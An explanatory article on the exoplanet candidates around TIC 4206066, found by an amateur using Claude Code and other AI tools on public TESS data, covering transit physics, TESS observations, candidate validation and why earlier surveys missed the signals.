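# TIC 4206066 and its two exoplanet candidates

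## How a planet shows up in a star's light, and what TESS measures

TIC 4206066 is a star about 116 light-years from Earth and a little smaller than the Sun. In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, an amateur with no telescope and no formal training in astronomy, found two repeating dips in its brightness, one every 3.18 days and a weaker one every 11.13 days. (Press coverage from October 2026 and his X account spell his name Pavel Rabtsevich.) He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI system for writing and running programs, and other AI tools to search public data from a NASA space telescope. A planet may be causing each of the dips, but both are still called candidates because nobody has yet shown that they are planets.

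Most planets around other stars, or exoplanets, are too faint and too close to their stars to photograph. Of the 6,366 known planets in the NASA Exoplanet Archive's September 2026 count, 97 were found by direct imaging and 4,708 by transits.

### Transits

A transit occurs when a planet passes in front of its star, as seen from Earth. The planet blocks a little of the starlight, so the star looks slightly fainter for a few hours. On a light curve, a plot of the star's measured brightness against time, the transit appears as a shallow dip that repeats once per orbit. Astronomers measure the dip's period, depth and duration.

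The period is the time from one dip to the next, which for a planet is the time it takes to orbit the star once. With an estimate of the star's mass, Kepler's third law gives the planet's distance from the star. A planet that circles a star of the Sun's mass in 3.18 days orbits at 0.042 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Observations spanning several years make the period very precise. Tripp (2026), in *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate...*, used data from 2019 to 2026 to measure the period of a candidate in the double star GJ 774 as 4.225138 days, with an uncertainty of less than one second. The period and the time of one transit together make an ephemeris, which is used to calculate when later dips will occur.

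The depth is the fraction of starlight that goes missing:

depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

The ratio of the radii is squared because the planet covers part of the star's disc, and a disc's area grows with the square of its radius. Earth's radius is 6,371 km and the Sun's is about 695,700 km. The ratio is 0.00916 and its square is 0.000084, so Earth crossing the Sun blocks about 84 parts per million (ppm) of the sunlight. Jupiter, roughly 11 times as wide as Earth, would block about 1%. Rabtsevych puts the inner candidate at a little over 1.4 times Earth's width. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would block about 165 ppm of the Sun's light, and somewhat more of a smaller star's.

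The depth gives only the planet's size relative to its star's. Tripp's candidate dims its star by 365 ppm, more than four times as much as Earth would dim the Sun, yet the planet would be only 0.70 times as wide as Earth because the star is a red dwarf about a third as wide as the Sun. The same planet would dim the Sun by about 41 ppm. Any error in the star's radius therefore causes an equal percentage error in the planet's radius. An error in the depth matters less because the planet's radius is proportional to the square root of the depth, so a 10% error in the depth changes the radius by about 5%.

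The formula also treats the star as a uniformly bright disc, whereas real stars look darker towards the edge, which rounds off the bottom of the notch. It also assumes that all the measured light comes from one star, which is often untrue of TESS measurements.

The duration is the time the planet takes to cross the disc. For a circular orbit that carries the planet across the middle of the star, it is approximately

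duration = (period / π) × (star radius / orbital radius)

The crossing lasts 13 hours for Earth and the Sun. Around a star just like the Sun, it lasts 2.7 hours for a 3.18-day orbit and about 4 hours for an 11.13-day orbit. It is shorter if the star is smaller or the planet's path misses the centre of the disc. PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, says that TIC 4206066 dims for about two hours roughly every three days, which is in the right range. The duration is useful mainly as a check of this kind. A ten-hour dip every three days would be very hard to explain by a planet crossing a Sun-like star.

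Most planets never transit, because their orbits do not line up with Earth. The chance of alignment is roughly the star's radius divided by the orbital radius, or 0.5% for a planet like Earth and about 11% for one on a 3.18-day orbit around a Sun-like star. Transit surveys watch enormous numbers of stars because the odds are usually low, and the higher odds for close orbits are part of why they find so many planets there.

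A single dip of 100 or 200 ppm can easily disappear in the scatter of the measurements. Astronomers therefore fold the light curve, cutting it into pieces one period long and overlaying them so that the transits line up. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of transits, so sixteen transits reduce it to a quarter. But a program that tries enough periods on enough stars will eventually line up noise that looks like a transit.

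### What TESS records

The data come from TESS, the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite, which NASA launched in 2018 and astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operate. TIC stands for TESS Input Catalog, the mission's catalogue of stars, and 4206066 is this star's number in it. According to NASA, TESS covers nearly all of the sky and mainly searches for planets that transit nearby stars, whereas its predecessor Kepler observed a small patch of sky deeply.

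TESS normally observes one patch of sky, called a sector, for about 27 days before it moves to the next. The length varies. According to *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* (Wright, 2026), the sector in which Rabtsevych began his search ran from November 2025 to early January 2026. In 27 days, a planet with a 3.18-day period makes eight or nine transits. One with an 11.13-day period makes two or three, and a gap in the data can remove one. Having so few transits would by itself make the 11.13-day signal at TIC 4206066 harder to establish, whatever its depth. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) limited its search of TESS data to periods between half a day and 16 days, partly because longer periods need more than one sector.

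TESS saves its measurements in two main forms. Full-frame images cover the whole field of view, and TESS saved them every 30 minutes in the first 26 sectors and every 10 minutes in sectors 27 to 55. For selected stars, it also saves a measurement every two minutes. A two-hour transit gets four points on the light curve at the 30-minute rate, twelve at the 10-minute rate and sixty at the two-minute rate. The faster rate does not collect more light, but it shows the transit's shape and start time much more clearly.

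The measured brightness also drifts for reasons unrelated to the star. NASA's processing software removes slow trends and corrects for light from neighbouring stars before most people see a light curve. Lafarga and colleagues then applied another filter, with a four-day window, to each light curve to remove slow variation while preserving anything as short as a transit.

The correction for neighbours matters because TESS has very large pixels. Each is about 21 arcseconds wide, so the full Moon would span only about 90 of them. At the distance of TIC 4206066, 21 arcseconds corresponds to about 750 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. A companion star could be well outside a planetary system like ours and still fall in the same pixel.

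Mixed light distorts the measurement in two ways. It can make a real planet look too small. If half of the light in the pixels comes from a neighbour, the dip is half as deep as it should be, and the planet's calculated radius is about 30% too low. Mixed light can also produce a false planet signal when it includes an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars in which one regularly passes in front of the other. If a faint binary far in the background contributes a thousandth of the light and an eclipse cuts the pair's combined brightness by 20%, the total drops by 200 ppm, as it would if a small planet passed in front of the bright star.

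The star of Tripp's candidate, for example, is one of a pair 17.6 arcseconds apart, less than a TESS pixel, so the planet could in principle belong to either. The companion is fainter, so it would have to dim by 1,089 ppm to account for the missing light. Tripp separated the light of the two stars with a model of how TESS blurs each of them, and measured the companion's dimming at 109 ± 115 ppm. This is strong evidence that the planet belongs to the brighter star. But in the 2026 data, about 40% of the dimming appeared at the companion's position, and Tripp has no explanation for it.

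All of these data are public, so Rabtsevych needed no telescope of his own. Lafarga and colleagues took their light curves from the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes, which anyone can use online.

### From signal to planet

A repeating dip that a search program picks out may not be a planet. It may be a false alarm, which is an apparent signal produced by noise or the instrument, or a false positive, which is a real dimming in the sky with some cause other than a planet orbiting the target star, such as a background eclipsing binary. More data from the same telescope help identify false alarms, since noise is unlikely to repeat on schedule. They help much less with false positives, because an eclipsing binary's dips repeat as regularly as a planet's. Not everyone makes this distinction. Lafarga and colleagues, for instance, include instrumental effects among their false positives.

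Tripp puts the probability that the signal is a false alarm below 0.03 and the probability that it is a false positive at 0.26. The second figure comes mainly from the possibility that the planet orbits the companion star, which would make it a false positive even though the planet is real. Tripp therefore describes the candidate as "not validated".

A signal that survives the first checks becomes a candidate, which NASA defines as a signal that is likely to be a planet but needs follow-up observations from other telescopes to confirm it. How likely depends a great deal on who did the checking. Lafarga and colleagues cite an earlier search of TESS data, called DTARPS, that produced 772 candidates, about half of which later tests suggested were false positives. That rate shouldn't be applied to TIC 4206066, because half of the DTARPS list consisted of signals in a range of sizes and periods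 where planets are known to be scarce.

A validated planet is a candidate for which the other explanations are very improbable, although nobody has measured its mass. The usual threshold is a probability of at least 0.99 that the candidate is a planet. The calculation compares the planet explanation with alternatives, such as an eclipsing binary at the target or in the background. Each explanation's weight is how common that arrangement of stars or planets is, multiplied by how well it would reproduce the observed dip. The planet's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

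Lafarga and colleagues use a variant in a program called RAVEN. Its machine-learning models, trained on simulated planets and false positives, compare the planet explanation with each type of false positive separately. The candidate's final score is the lowest of the resulting probabilities, so one plausible false-positive explanation is enough to prevent validation. They newly validated 118 planets from a search of about 2.26 million stars and found more than 2,000 other promising candidates that fell short of validation. Any such calculation is limited because it covers only the explanations on its list.

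A confirmed planet is one that astronomers accept on independent evidence, usually a measured mass. They measure the mass from the star's radial velocity, its motion towards or away from Earth. A planet pulls its star around a small orbit, which shifts the lines in the star's spectrum back and forth with the planet's period, and a heavier planet shifts them more. Astronomers can also recognise an eclipsing binary this way, because a star pulls far harder than a planet does and causes much larger shifts. With a mass and a radius, they can calculate the planet's density and begin to work out what it is made of.

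Catalogues use the word "confirmed" more loosely. Of the 6,366 planets that the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed as confirmed in September 2026, 2,177 had a measured mass, 1,095 had a minimum mass, and nearly half had neither. Many of the planets with neither are validated planets, which the archive includes in the same total.

News reports are even less precise. Wright wrote that NASA's AI model ExoMiner++ had identified around 7,000 exoplanets in TESS data, but NASA's article about the model calls them candidates.

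### Current totals

The number of confirmed exoplanets has been rising quickly. The NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 6,366 on 11 September 2026, including 936 from TESS. In October, 70 planets added in a single week brought the total to 6,445 and took TESS past 1,000, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, an announcement from IPAC, the Caltech centre that hosts the archive. By 12 November the total was 6,470, according to Akhbarona's *ناسا تضيف ستة كواكب إلى أرشيفها بينها عملاقان يدوران حول نجم واحد* (2026), a Moroccan news report on that day's additions.

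Candidates are harder to count. NASA's list of TESS candidates had 8,148 entries on 8 September 2026, but according to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TESS Project Candidates* page, it also includes planets known before TESS observed them and signals since shown to be false positives. Of the entries, 4,835 had not yet been confirmed or ruled out. Most candidates need follow-up observations, often with a second telescope, and IPAC attributes the backlog to the time this takes. Other teams keep their own lists, with different criteria for inclusion. EarthSky reported on one survey of TESS data that found more than 10,000 new candidates, more than NASA's entire list.

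## The star TIC 4206066

In the press coverage of October 2026, Wright puts the star about 116 light-years away and describes it as a little smaller than the Sun, but gives no source or error for either estimate. Neither Wright nor Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news report *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA*, gives the star's position, brightness, temperature, mass, spectral type, rotation period, level of magnetic activity, or any name besides its TIC number.

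TIC 4206066 probably has several other names. The TIC draws mainly on Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping telescope, and 2MASS, an infrared survey of the whole sky, so a typical entry also lists the star's number in each. The Gliese catalogue, the source of the name GJ 774, covers stars only out to about 25 parsecs (82 light-years), and TIC 4206066 is probably too far away to be in it.

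### Distance

Astronomers measure the distance to a nearby star by its parallax. As Earth goes round the Sun, the star appears to shift back and forth against much more distant stars, and the parallax is half of the full shift. A star with a parallax of one arcsecond, or 1/3,600 of a degree, is by definition one parsec away, which is 3.26 light-years. A smaller parallax means a greater distance:

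distance in parsecs = 1 / parallax in arcseconds

The star is 116 light-years (35.6 parsecs) away, so its parallax should be about 28 milliarcseconds, roughly the apparent width of a small coin seen from 150 km away.

Gaia measures angles of this size precisely. For a different star with a similar catalog number, NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* lists a parallax of 7.794 ± 0.021 milliarcseconds and a distance of 127.8 parsecs, with an error of about 0.3%. (Dividing 1 by the parallax in arcseconds gives 128.3 parsecs. The difference matches a known bias in Gaia's second data release, which made parallaxes about 0.029 milliarcseconds too small on average.) An error of 0.021 milliarcseconds on a parallax of 28 milliarcseconds would be less than 0.1%, or about a tenth of a light-year. If the distance of 116 light-years comes from Gaia, as it does for most TIC stars, it is probably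 the most reliable published figure for TIC 4206066.

### Temperature, radius and mass

Nobody can measure the width of most stars directly, because they look like points even in large telescopes. The TIC calculates it instead. For a star like the Sun, the calculation starts with the temperature, which comes from a spectrum if a survey has taken one and otherwise from the star's colour, since hotter stars are bluer. The star's apparent brightness and its distance then give its luminosity, the total light it emits, after corrections for dust along the way and for light outside the range that Gaia records. A hot surface emits far more light per square metre than a cool one, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the luminosity and the temperature together fix the size of the surface:

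star radius = √luminosity / temperature²

with all three in units of the Sun's values. TIC 206466666, for example, has a temperature of 4,620 kelvin (K), or 80% of the Sun's. If its luminosity is 18.4% of the Sun's, its radius is 0.43 / 0.64, or 0.67 of the Sun's, which is the radius that the archive lists.

Most of the error in the radius comes from the temperature, which the formula squares. For a Sun-like star, the TIC's temperature error is typically 100 to 150 K, or about 2.5%, which produces an error of about 5% in the radius. The error in a nearby star's distance adds little. The mass is less certain than the radius, with a typical error of 10 to 15%, because the TIC estimates it from an average relation between the temperatures and masses of ordinary stars. The TIC treats stars cooler than about 4,000 K separately, using relations based on their infrared brightness.

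A hidden companion can cause a much larger error in the star's radius, and so in the planet's, than the usual 5%. If a star is actually two identical stars too close together to separate, their combined light doubles the luminosity listed in the catalogue, which makes the calculated radius 41% too large.

Taken at face value, "a little smaller than the Sun" suggests a radius of perhaps 0.8 to 0.95 times the Sun's. An ordinary star of that size would be a late G or early K type, slightly more orange than the Sun, with a temperature of roughly 5,000 to 5,700 K.

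But another of Wright's figures, Rabtsevych's predicted surface temperature of around 1,000°F (540°C) for the inner candidate, doesn't fit that description. A dark planet on a 3.18-day orbit around a star with 0.9 of the Sun's radius and a temperature of 5,500 K would be at about 1,770°F if its heat spread evenly around it. To stay at 1,000°F, it would have to reflect about 80% of the starlight, more than Venus does. A cooler star would explain the figure more naturally. If the star had a temperature of about 4,100 K and 0.63 of the Sun's radius, typical of a late K dwarf, the same planet would be at about 1,020°F.

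Either the predicted temperature rests on an unusual assumption, or the star is much smaller than Wright's wording suggests. The star's catalogue entry would probably show which is right.

The star's brightness depends on which is right. At 35.6 parsecs the Sun would have a magnitude of 7.6 (larger numbers are fainter), too faint for the naked eye but easy to see with binoculars. A star slightly smaller than the Sun would be about magnitude 8 or 9 and would very likely have a number in the Henry Draper (HD) catalogue, which covers most stars of that brightness. A late K dwarf would be close to magnitude 11 and might not be in the catalogue.

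Even magnitude 11 is fairly bright for a star with a planet candidate. Astronomers can study a transiting planet in detail only if its star is bright enough for precise measurements of its light and spectrum, and NASA built TESS to find such systems (Winn 2024, *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite*).

The star's rotation period and magnetic activity would also be useful to know. As a star rotates, its dark spots make its brightness rise and fall over days or weeks, and magnetic activity disturbs the spectral lines used to measure a planet's mass. The Sun takes about 25 days to rotate once at its equator. A star rotating that slowly barely completes one turn during an ordinary TESS sector, and the filters that prepare a light curve for a transit search tend to remove such slow changes in brightness.

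### Companions and neighbours

Wright and Darth Sahara neither mention a stellar companion to TIC 4206066 nor report searching for one. A little under half of Sun-like stars have at least one, so TIC 4206066 could well have one too. Typical separations are around 50 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, which at 35.6 parsecs would put the two stars about 1.4 arcseconds apart, close enough to share a single TESS pixel. The stars of GJ 774, which are 17.6 arcseconds apart, would be only about 6 arcseconds apart at the distance of TIC 4206066.

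Gaia's images are much sharper than those from TESS. Gaia can usually separate two stars about an arcsecond apart unless the brighter one's glare hides the fainter one, so its catalogue is a good place to look for neighbours. A true companion has nearly the same parallax and motion across the sky as the star, while a background star has a much smaller parallax and usually moves differently.

Gaia's measurements can also reveal some companions that Gaia can't detect directly. A star's parallax is measured by fitting its changing position with a model of a single star that drifts steadily across the sky and shifts back and forth once a year. The catalogue lists the quality of this fit as the renormalised unit weight error (RUWE). A value near 1 means the model fits about as well as the measurement errors allow. Astronomers often treat a value above about 1.4 as a sign of a poor fit, possibly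 because a companion is pulling the star off its expected path.

At this distance, the test is sensitive. A star with 0.9 of the Sun's mass and a faint companion with 0.3, separated by twice the distance between Earth and the Sun, would orbit each other every 2.6 years. The brighter star would move around a circle with a radius of about 14 milliarcseconds, hundreds of times the error on the parallax of TIC 4206066. Gaia's third data release covers 34 months, long enough to record the whole orbit. The inner candidate's effect would be too small to measure, since even with three times Earth's mass it would move the star by only about a hundred-thousandth of a milliarcsecond.

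A RUWE near 1 would therefore make a companion like that very unlikely, but it would not rule out all companions. In a wide pair that takes centuries to orbit, the star's path over 34 months is almost straight, so the single-star model still fits. Two identical stars can also go undetected if Gaia doesn't separate them, because the centre of their combined light stays still while they orbit it. The press reports do not give the star's RUWE.

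Unrelated stars directly behind the target are another problem, but the target's own motion can help reveal them. At 35.6 parsecs, a star travelling sideways at a typical 30 km per second moves about 0.18 arcseconds a year, or about 13 arcseconds since the photographic sky surveys of the early 1950s. A photograph from that time may therefore show anything the target now hides. Tripp used old photographic plates this way, along with other tests, to rule out an unrelated eclipsing binary behind GJ 774.

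Gaia's fourth data release offers a further check because it includes epoch photometry, the individual, dated brightness measurements of each star, for the entire sky (Cowing 2026, *Gaia Data Release 4*). If a neighbour of TIC 4206066 dims by a fifth every 3.18 days, those measurements could show it.

### When TESS observed the star

Rabtsevych began his search in Sector 98, which ran from 9 November 2025 to 5 January 2026 according to MIT's *Observation Sector 98*. Wright reports that Rabtsevych found the dips there and then looked at measurements from 2020 and 2018.

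Sectors 97 and 98 each lasted four of TESS's 13.7-day orbits around Earth instead of the usual two, according to STScI, which runs the public archive of TESS data. NASA's *Sector 98* lists 55.94 days of data and 1.46 days of pauses. The first two pauses each followed about a week of observing and lasted about five hours, long enough for TESS to miss a two-hour transit completely.

Wright gives no sector numbers for 2018 and 2020, but the time of year narrows the possibilities. TESS points roughly away from the Sun, so its ordinary surveys of the southern sky return to the same area at about the same time of year. The earlier data should therefore also come from around November and December, in Sector 5 or 6 in 2018 and Sector 32 or 33 in 2020.

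The latest observation was in Sector 110. MIT's *Observation Sector 110* gives its dates as 31 October to 26 November 2026, the same dates Rabtsevych requested. It was one of sixteen "rolled" sectors, for which TESS turned its long field of view at an angle to the usual direction. The previous sector may also have included the star, since the pointings in MIT's *Observation Sector 109* show that it covered a neighbouring, partly overlapping area.

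| Season | Sector | Dates | Does it cover the star? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 or 6 | 15 November 2018 to 7 January 2019 for the two together | Yes, but the sector number is inferred |
| 2020 | 32 or 33 | 19 November 2020 to 13 January 2021 for the two together | Yes, but the sector number is inferred |
| 2025–26 | 98 | 9 November 2025 to 5 January 2026 | Yes |
| October 2026 | 109 | 5 to 31 October 2026 | Possibly |
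| November 2026 | 110 | 31 October to 26 November 2026 | Yes, from the matching dates |

These are the seasons that Rabtsevych used or requested, and TESS may have recorded the star in others.

TESS's pointings also show roughly where the star is. The telescope's four cameras together cover a strip of sky 24 degrees wide and 96 degrees long. The strips for Sectors 98 and 110 overlap between about 4 and 6 hours of right ascension (the sky's equivalent of longitude) and between about −30 and +15 degrees of declination (its equivalent of latitude). Most of that area is in Orion, Lepus and eastern Eridanus, with some in southern Taurus. The star should be in one of these constellations or just outside them, but the overlap is far too large to identify it.

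The length of Sector 98 especially helps with the weaker signal, because a planet with an 11.13-day period would transit about five times in 56 days instead of the usual two or three. The inner candidate would transit 17 or 18 times. With eight or nine transits from each of the two earlier seasons, its total would be 33 to 36, minus any lost in gaps.

Rabtsevych counted only 23 dips in the three sets of data, according to Darth Sahara, who does not say how many came from each. Gaps of a few hours probably do not explain the whole shortfall. The count is closer to the number expected from three ordinary sectors, so he may have used only part of Sector 98 or left out dips that were too noisy to count.

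## How the two signals were found

Rabtsevych was a 28-year-old product manager living in Spain when he did the search. According to Wright, he started with Sector 98 light curves for more than 126,000 stars and gave them to three AI tools: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Jev, from the company TypeSafe. He asked them to look for repeating dips in brightness that might be caused by planets, then narrowed down the results over many rounds and settled on TIC 4206066. The search and the tests on that star took about two weeks.

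TESS measures at most about 20,000 stars per sector every two minutes, so most of the 126,000 light curves must have come from full-frame images, which TESS has saved every 200 seconds since Sector 56. That gives about 24,000 measurements per star in Sector 98, or three billion for the whole set if the search used all of them.

No language model could read that many numbers directly, so the AI tools almost certainly wrote programs to do the searching, as coding agents usually do with data. Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy*, a guide that uses exoplanet transits as its example, describes Claude Code as a command-line tool that writes code, runs it, and tests and revises it until it works as expected. The guide recommends using AI as a coding partner rather than as an "oracle" that extracts insights from raw data.

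### Who did what

Rabtsevych told Wright he planned the search, chose the tests, judged whether each result was strong enough and decided what to keep. He also said he pushed the models "round after round" to improve their methods and checked their answers against other models. By this account, the models did the programming and much of the technical design, while he directed the work. The press reports include no prompts, code or logs that would show how the work was divided.

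It is even less clear what each tool did. The only task the reports attribute to a specific tool is a set of 74 tests on the finished hypothesis, which he ran with Claude Code. They don't specify which tool wrote the search program, which one first picked out TIC 4206066, or what Jev contributed. Darth Sahara mentions the three tools only in connection with checking the hypothesis, whereas Wright says all three were used in the original search.

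His standard for a "strong enough" result is also unknown. Someone with no training in astronomy might well learn what counts as strong from the same models whose work he is judging. Checking one model against another would catch some mistakes, but probably not those that both models make.

A similar search with Codex is better documented. 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an OpenAI blog post, describes how Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer and amateur astronomer, searched Kepler telescope data on about 100,000 stars. Codex compared several published search methods and combined them into one program, which Bond repeatedly tested and revised. One of the program's two AI agents scanned the light curves for suspicious signals, and the other examined those signals more closely.

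Bond's program flagged more than 200 signals. Ten came from already confirmed planets, which persuaded him that the program could find the kind of signal he wanted. An astronomer at the SETI Institute later reran the search independently and found the same two signals Bond had singled out. The reports on Rabtsevych mention neither a count of known planets recovered nor an independent rerun.

They also don't say how many stars remained after each round. Wanderers, a volunteer project that uses AI agents to check TESS signals, reported 23 strong repeating signals in its first batch of 1,998 stars and ruled out all of them. At that rate, 126,000 stars would produce about 1,450 repeating signals, or roughly 250 at Bond's rate. The real number depends on the threshold, but Rabtsevych or his tools probably had to reject hundreds of signals to arrive at this one.

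### Box least squares

The standard algorithm for finding transits is box least squares (BLS), which Géza Kovács, Shay Zucker and Tsevi Mazeh published in 2002. It treats a transit as a rectangular notch in an otherwise flat light curve, and looks for the notch that best fits the data:

1. Choose a trial period and fold the light curve at that period.
2. Choose a starting point and a width for the box, and compare the average brightness inside it with the average outside. The difference is the depth.
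3. Repeat with other starting points and widths, and keep the best fit.
4. Repeat the whole process for thousands of other periods, and rank the results by signal-to-noise ratio.

A simple version of the ratio, used by *Live Results from NASA TESS Data*, an amateur software project, is

signal-to-noise = depth / (scatter / √N)

where the scatter is the typical spread of the measurements outside the box and N is the number of measurements inside it.

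Suppose that a telescope measures an imaginary star once a day for twelve days. In ppm above or below the star's normal brightness, the results are +60, −150, −70, +50, −260, −40, −60, −170, +70, +40, −220 and −50. Folding them at a trial period of three days puts days 1, 4, 7 and 10 together, then days 2, 5, 8 and 11, and so on:

| Position in the cycle | Measurements (ppm) | Average (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
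| First day | +60, +50, −60, +40 | +22.5 |
| Second day | −150, −260, −170, −220 | −200 |
| Third day | −70, −40, +70, −50 | −22.5 |

The best box is one day wide and covers the second day. The eight measurements outside it average zero, with a scatter of 60 ppm, so the depth is 200 ppm and the signal-to-noise ratio is 200 / (60 / √4), or 6.7.

At a trial period of four days, the dips no longer line up. The best one-day box is only 67 ppm deep, and the scatter outside it rises to 119 ppm because most of the real dips now fall there. The ratio falls to about 1. At six days, twice the true period, half the dips still line up and the ratio is 3.4. A real signal therefore also produces weaker peaks at related periods, which a program can mistake for more planets.

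A real search needs far more trials. *Live Results from NASA TESS Data* tests 15,000 periods, 200 positions and 8 widths, or 24 million boxes per star. With those settings, a search of 126,000 stars would test about three trillion boxes. If the noise were perfectly random and every box were independent, about 3,000 boxes would exceed the amateur project's minimum ratio of 6 by chance, but only about two would exceed the 7.1 required by NASA's main search of TESS data. The boxes overlap, which lowers both numbers, but instrumental glitches raise them. The imaginary star would pass the amateur project's threshold but not NASA's.

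Rabtsevych may well have used BLS, but the press coverage does not name his algorithm. Wright describes Rabtsevych's record on Zenodo, a public research archive, only as a list of times when the star should dim. In the opening of his X thread of 7 October, as quoted by PCWPlus, Rabtsevych announces a planet "hiding in NASA telescope data for seven years" but does not mention a method.

The search may have used BLS, because free versions are easy to find and other amateurs use it. *Live Results from NASA TESS Data* uses BLS, as does *Finding New Worlds* (2026), a blog post about a search of Kepler data. That search follows the usual steps of downloading the light curves, cleaning them, removing slow trends, running BLS, and testing the program on known planets. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, a research scientist at the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told Wright that people will probably keep using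 AI tools "to string together publicly available code" for planet searches. A coding agent asked to find transits would probably choose BLS or a similar method that replaces the box with a more realistic, rounded dip.

### Checking the 2018 and 2020 data

Wright reports that the dips Rabtsevych found in Sector 98 also appeared in the 2020 and 2018 data, with the same period.

A planet with a 3.18-day period completes about 574 orbits in five years. If Sector 98 gave the period to within one minute, the predicted times could be wrong by 574 minutes, or almost ten hours, in 2020 and by more than thirteen hours in 2018. The dips last only about two hours, so to find them in the older data, he or a program would have had to search around the predicted times or run a new search.

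Even so, this test is much easier to interpret than the original search. The period is already known almost exactly, and only about ten two-hour windows fit within the ten-hour error on either side of a predicted time in 2020, so noise is far less likely to produce a planet-like dip than it was among trillions of boxes. A modest dip at the right period in 2020 is therefore better evidence than an equally strong dip found by searching 126,000 stars. It would be weaker evidence if Rabtsevych tried many periods, widths and cleaning methods on the old data until a dip appeared. Wright doesn't say whether he did.

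### The 11.13-day signal

Wright says only that further "AI-assisted digging" revealed the second signal, and that Rabtsevych finds it less convincing than the first. He doesn't name the tool or data used. Astronomers usually look for a second planet by deleting the measurements taken during the first planet's transits and running the search again. Otherwise, the stronger signal and its related periods can dominate the results.

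Even if its dips were as deep as the first signal's, the second signal would have a signal-to-noise ratio about two-thirds as high, because it has less than a third as many transits, though each lasts about 50% longer.

The two periods also match oddly well. To within rounding, 11.13 is 3.5 times 3.18, so the outer candidate would complete two orbits for every seven of the inner one. Two unrelated periods would come this close to a whole or half multiple only about 3% of the time. The match could easily be chance, and real planets sometimes have periods in simple ratios.

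But the match could also mean that the second signal is a leftover of the first. If one 11.13-day dip coincides with a 3.18-day dip, every second 11.13-day dip after it will too. A search that had not fully removed the first signal could then find a weaker dip every 11.13 days, even with no second planet. This explanation fails if the two sets of dips never coincide, but the press reports give neither the timings nor the depth of the second signal.

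### Why earlier searches did not report the star

The coverage presents the planet as previously unknown, but doesn't say whether Rabtsevych checked the existing lists of candidates. Tripp did this for GJ 774, searching NASA's official candidates (TESS Objects of Interest), candidates submitted by the community, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, the RAVEN and ExoMiner++ catalogues, and two other databases. Until someone publishes a similar check for TIC 4206066, any explanation of why earlier searches might have missed the planet is inference, and one of those searches may already have listed it.

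Five large efforts are the obvious places to look for the two signals. Two are the TESS mission's pipelines, one run by NASA's Science Processing Operations Center (SPOC) and the other, the Quick-Look Pipeline, run by MIT. The others are RAVEN, NASA's ExoMiner++, and T16, a search by a group at Princeton University.

| Search | Stars | Data | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Up to about 20,000 per sector | Two-minute measurements | Signal-to-noise of at least 7.1 |
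| Quick-Look Pipeline | Brighter than about magnitude 13.5 | Full-frame images | A cut on signal strength, then human review |
| RAVEN | About 2.26 million | Full-frame images, 2018 to 2022 | Periods of 0.5 to 16 days, dips deeper than 300 ppm |
| ExoMiner++ | Those with a possible transit already detected | Signals from SPOC | Does no search of its own |
| T16 | More than 80 million, down to magnitude 16 | Full-frame images, 2018 to 2019 | Only one year of data |

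The signal's strength in the older data can be estimated from the precision TESS was designed to reach, about 200 ppm in an hour for a magnitude-10 star. If TIC 4206066 is slightly smaller than the Sun and has a magnitude of about 8.5, the error over two hours would be about 70 ppm. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would cause a dip of about 200 ppm, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8 in an ordinary sector with eight transits and almost 12 in the double-length Sector 98. If the star is a late K dwarf instead, it is fainter but the dip is deeper, so the ratio would be nearly the same.

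On these figures, the inner candidate was close to the threshold in both 2018 and 2020. A little extra noise from the star, or a gap that removed two transits, could have hidden it from a search of either sector alone. The outer candidate would have been below the threshold of 7.1 even if its dips were as deep as the inner candidate's. Tripp notes that weak signals cross the threshold as TESS collects more data, and the data from Sector 98 may have had that effect here.

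SPOC's search of the two-minute data could also have missed the star because it covers only selected stars. Rabtsevych's request for two-minute measurements in November 2026 would make most sense if TESS had not already been making them, though this isn't stated in the reports. Even a signal that crosses the threshold may not become a TESS Object of Interest. GJ 774's signal reached 7.95 in a SPOC search that combined several sectors, but it never became one.

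If SPOC never flagged TIC 4206066, ExoMiner++ would not have found the two signals either. According to NASA, ExoMiner++ sorts possible transits to predict which ones are planets, so it can only assess signals that have already been flagged.

RAVEN probably had the data for TIC 4206066. It used light curves that SPOC makes from the full-frame images, and SPOC gives priority to stars within 100 parsecs. TIC 4206066 is well inside that limit. Both candidates' periods are within RAVEN's range, and its search covered 2018 and 2020. Universe Today's *Scouring TESS Data With AI Reveals a Hundred New Exoplanets* reports that nearly 1,000 of RAVEN's candidates were entirely new, and University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets* says that RAVEN's newly validated planets include previously unknown pairs around the same star.

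The candidate is probably missing from the catalogue because its dip is too shallow. RAVEN's developers built its first version for dips deeper than 300 ppm, and a 200 ppm dip would not qualify. But this explanation depends on the star's size, which is uncertain. If the star is a late K dwarf with 0.63 of the Sun's radius, the same planet would cause a dip of more than 400 ppm, which RAVEN could have considered, and its absence would need another explanation.

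T16 covers many more stars but used less data on each one. Roth and Hartman (2026) report 10,091 new candidates, 411 stars with only one transit, and 1,052 candidates that were already known. They say the search is especially useful for faint stars, where only fairly large planets cause dips deep enough to stand out from the noise. It covered TESS's first year, so it would have had only the 2018 observations of TIC 4206066, taken at the slow 30-minute rate.

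That leaves the Quick-Look Pipeline, which should have included a star this bright. The signal may have been too weak for it in the two earlier sectors, but that does not explain Sector 98 well. The star may be noisier than the estimate assumes. Alternatively, the pipeline may have flagged the signal, and reviewers either rejected it or had not yet dealt with it.

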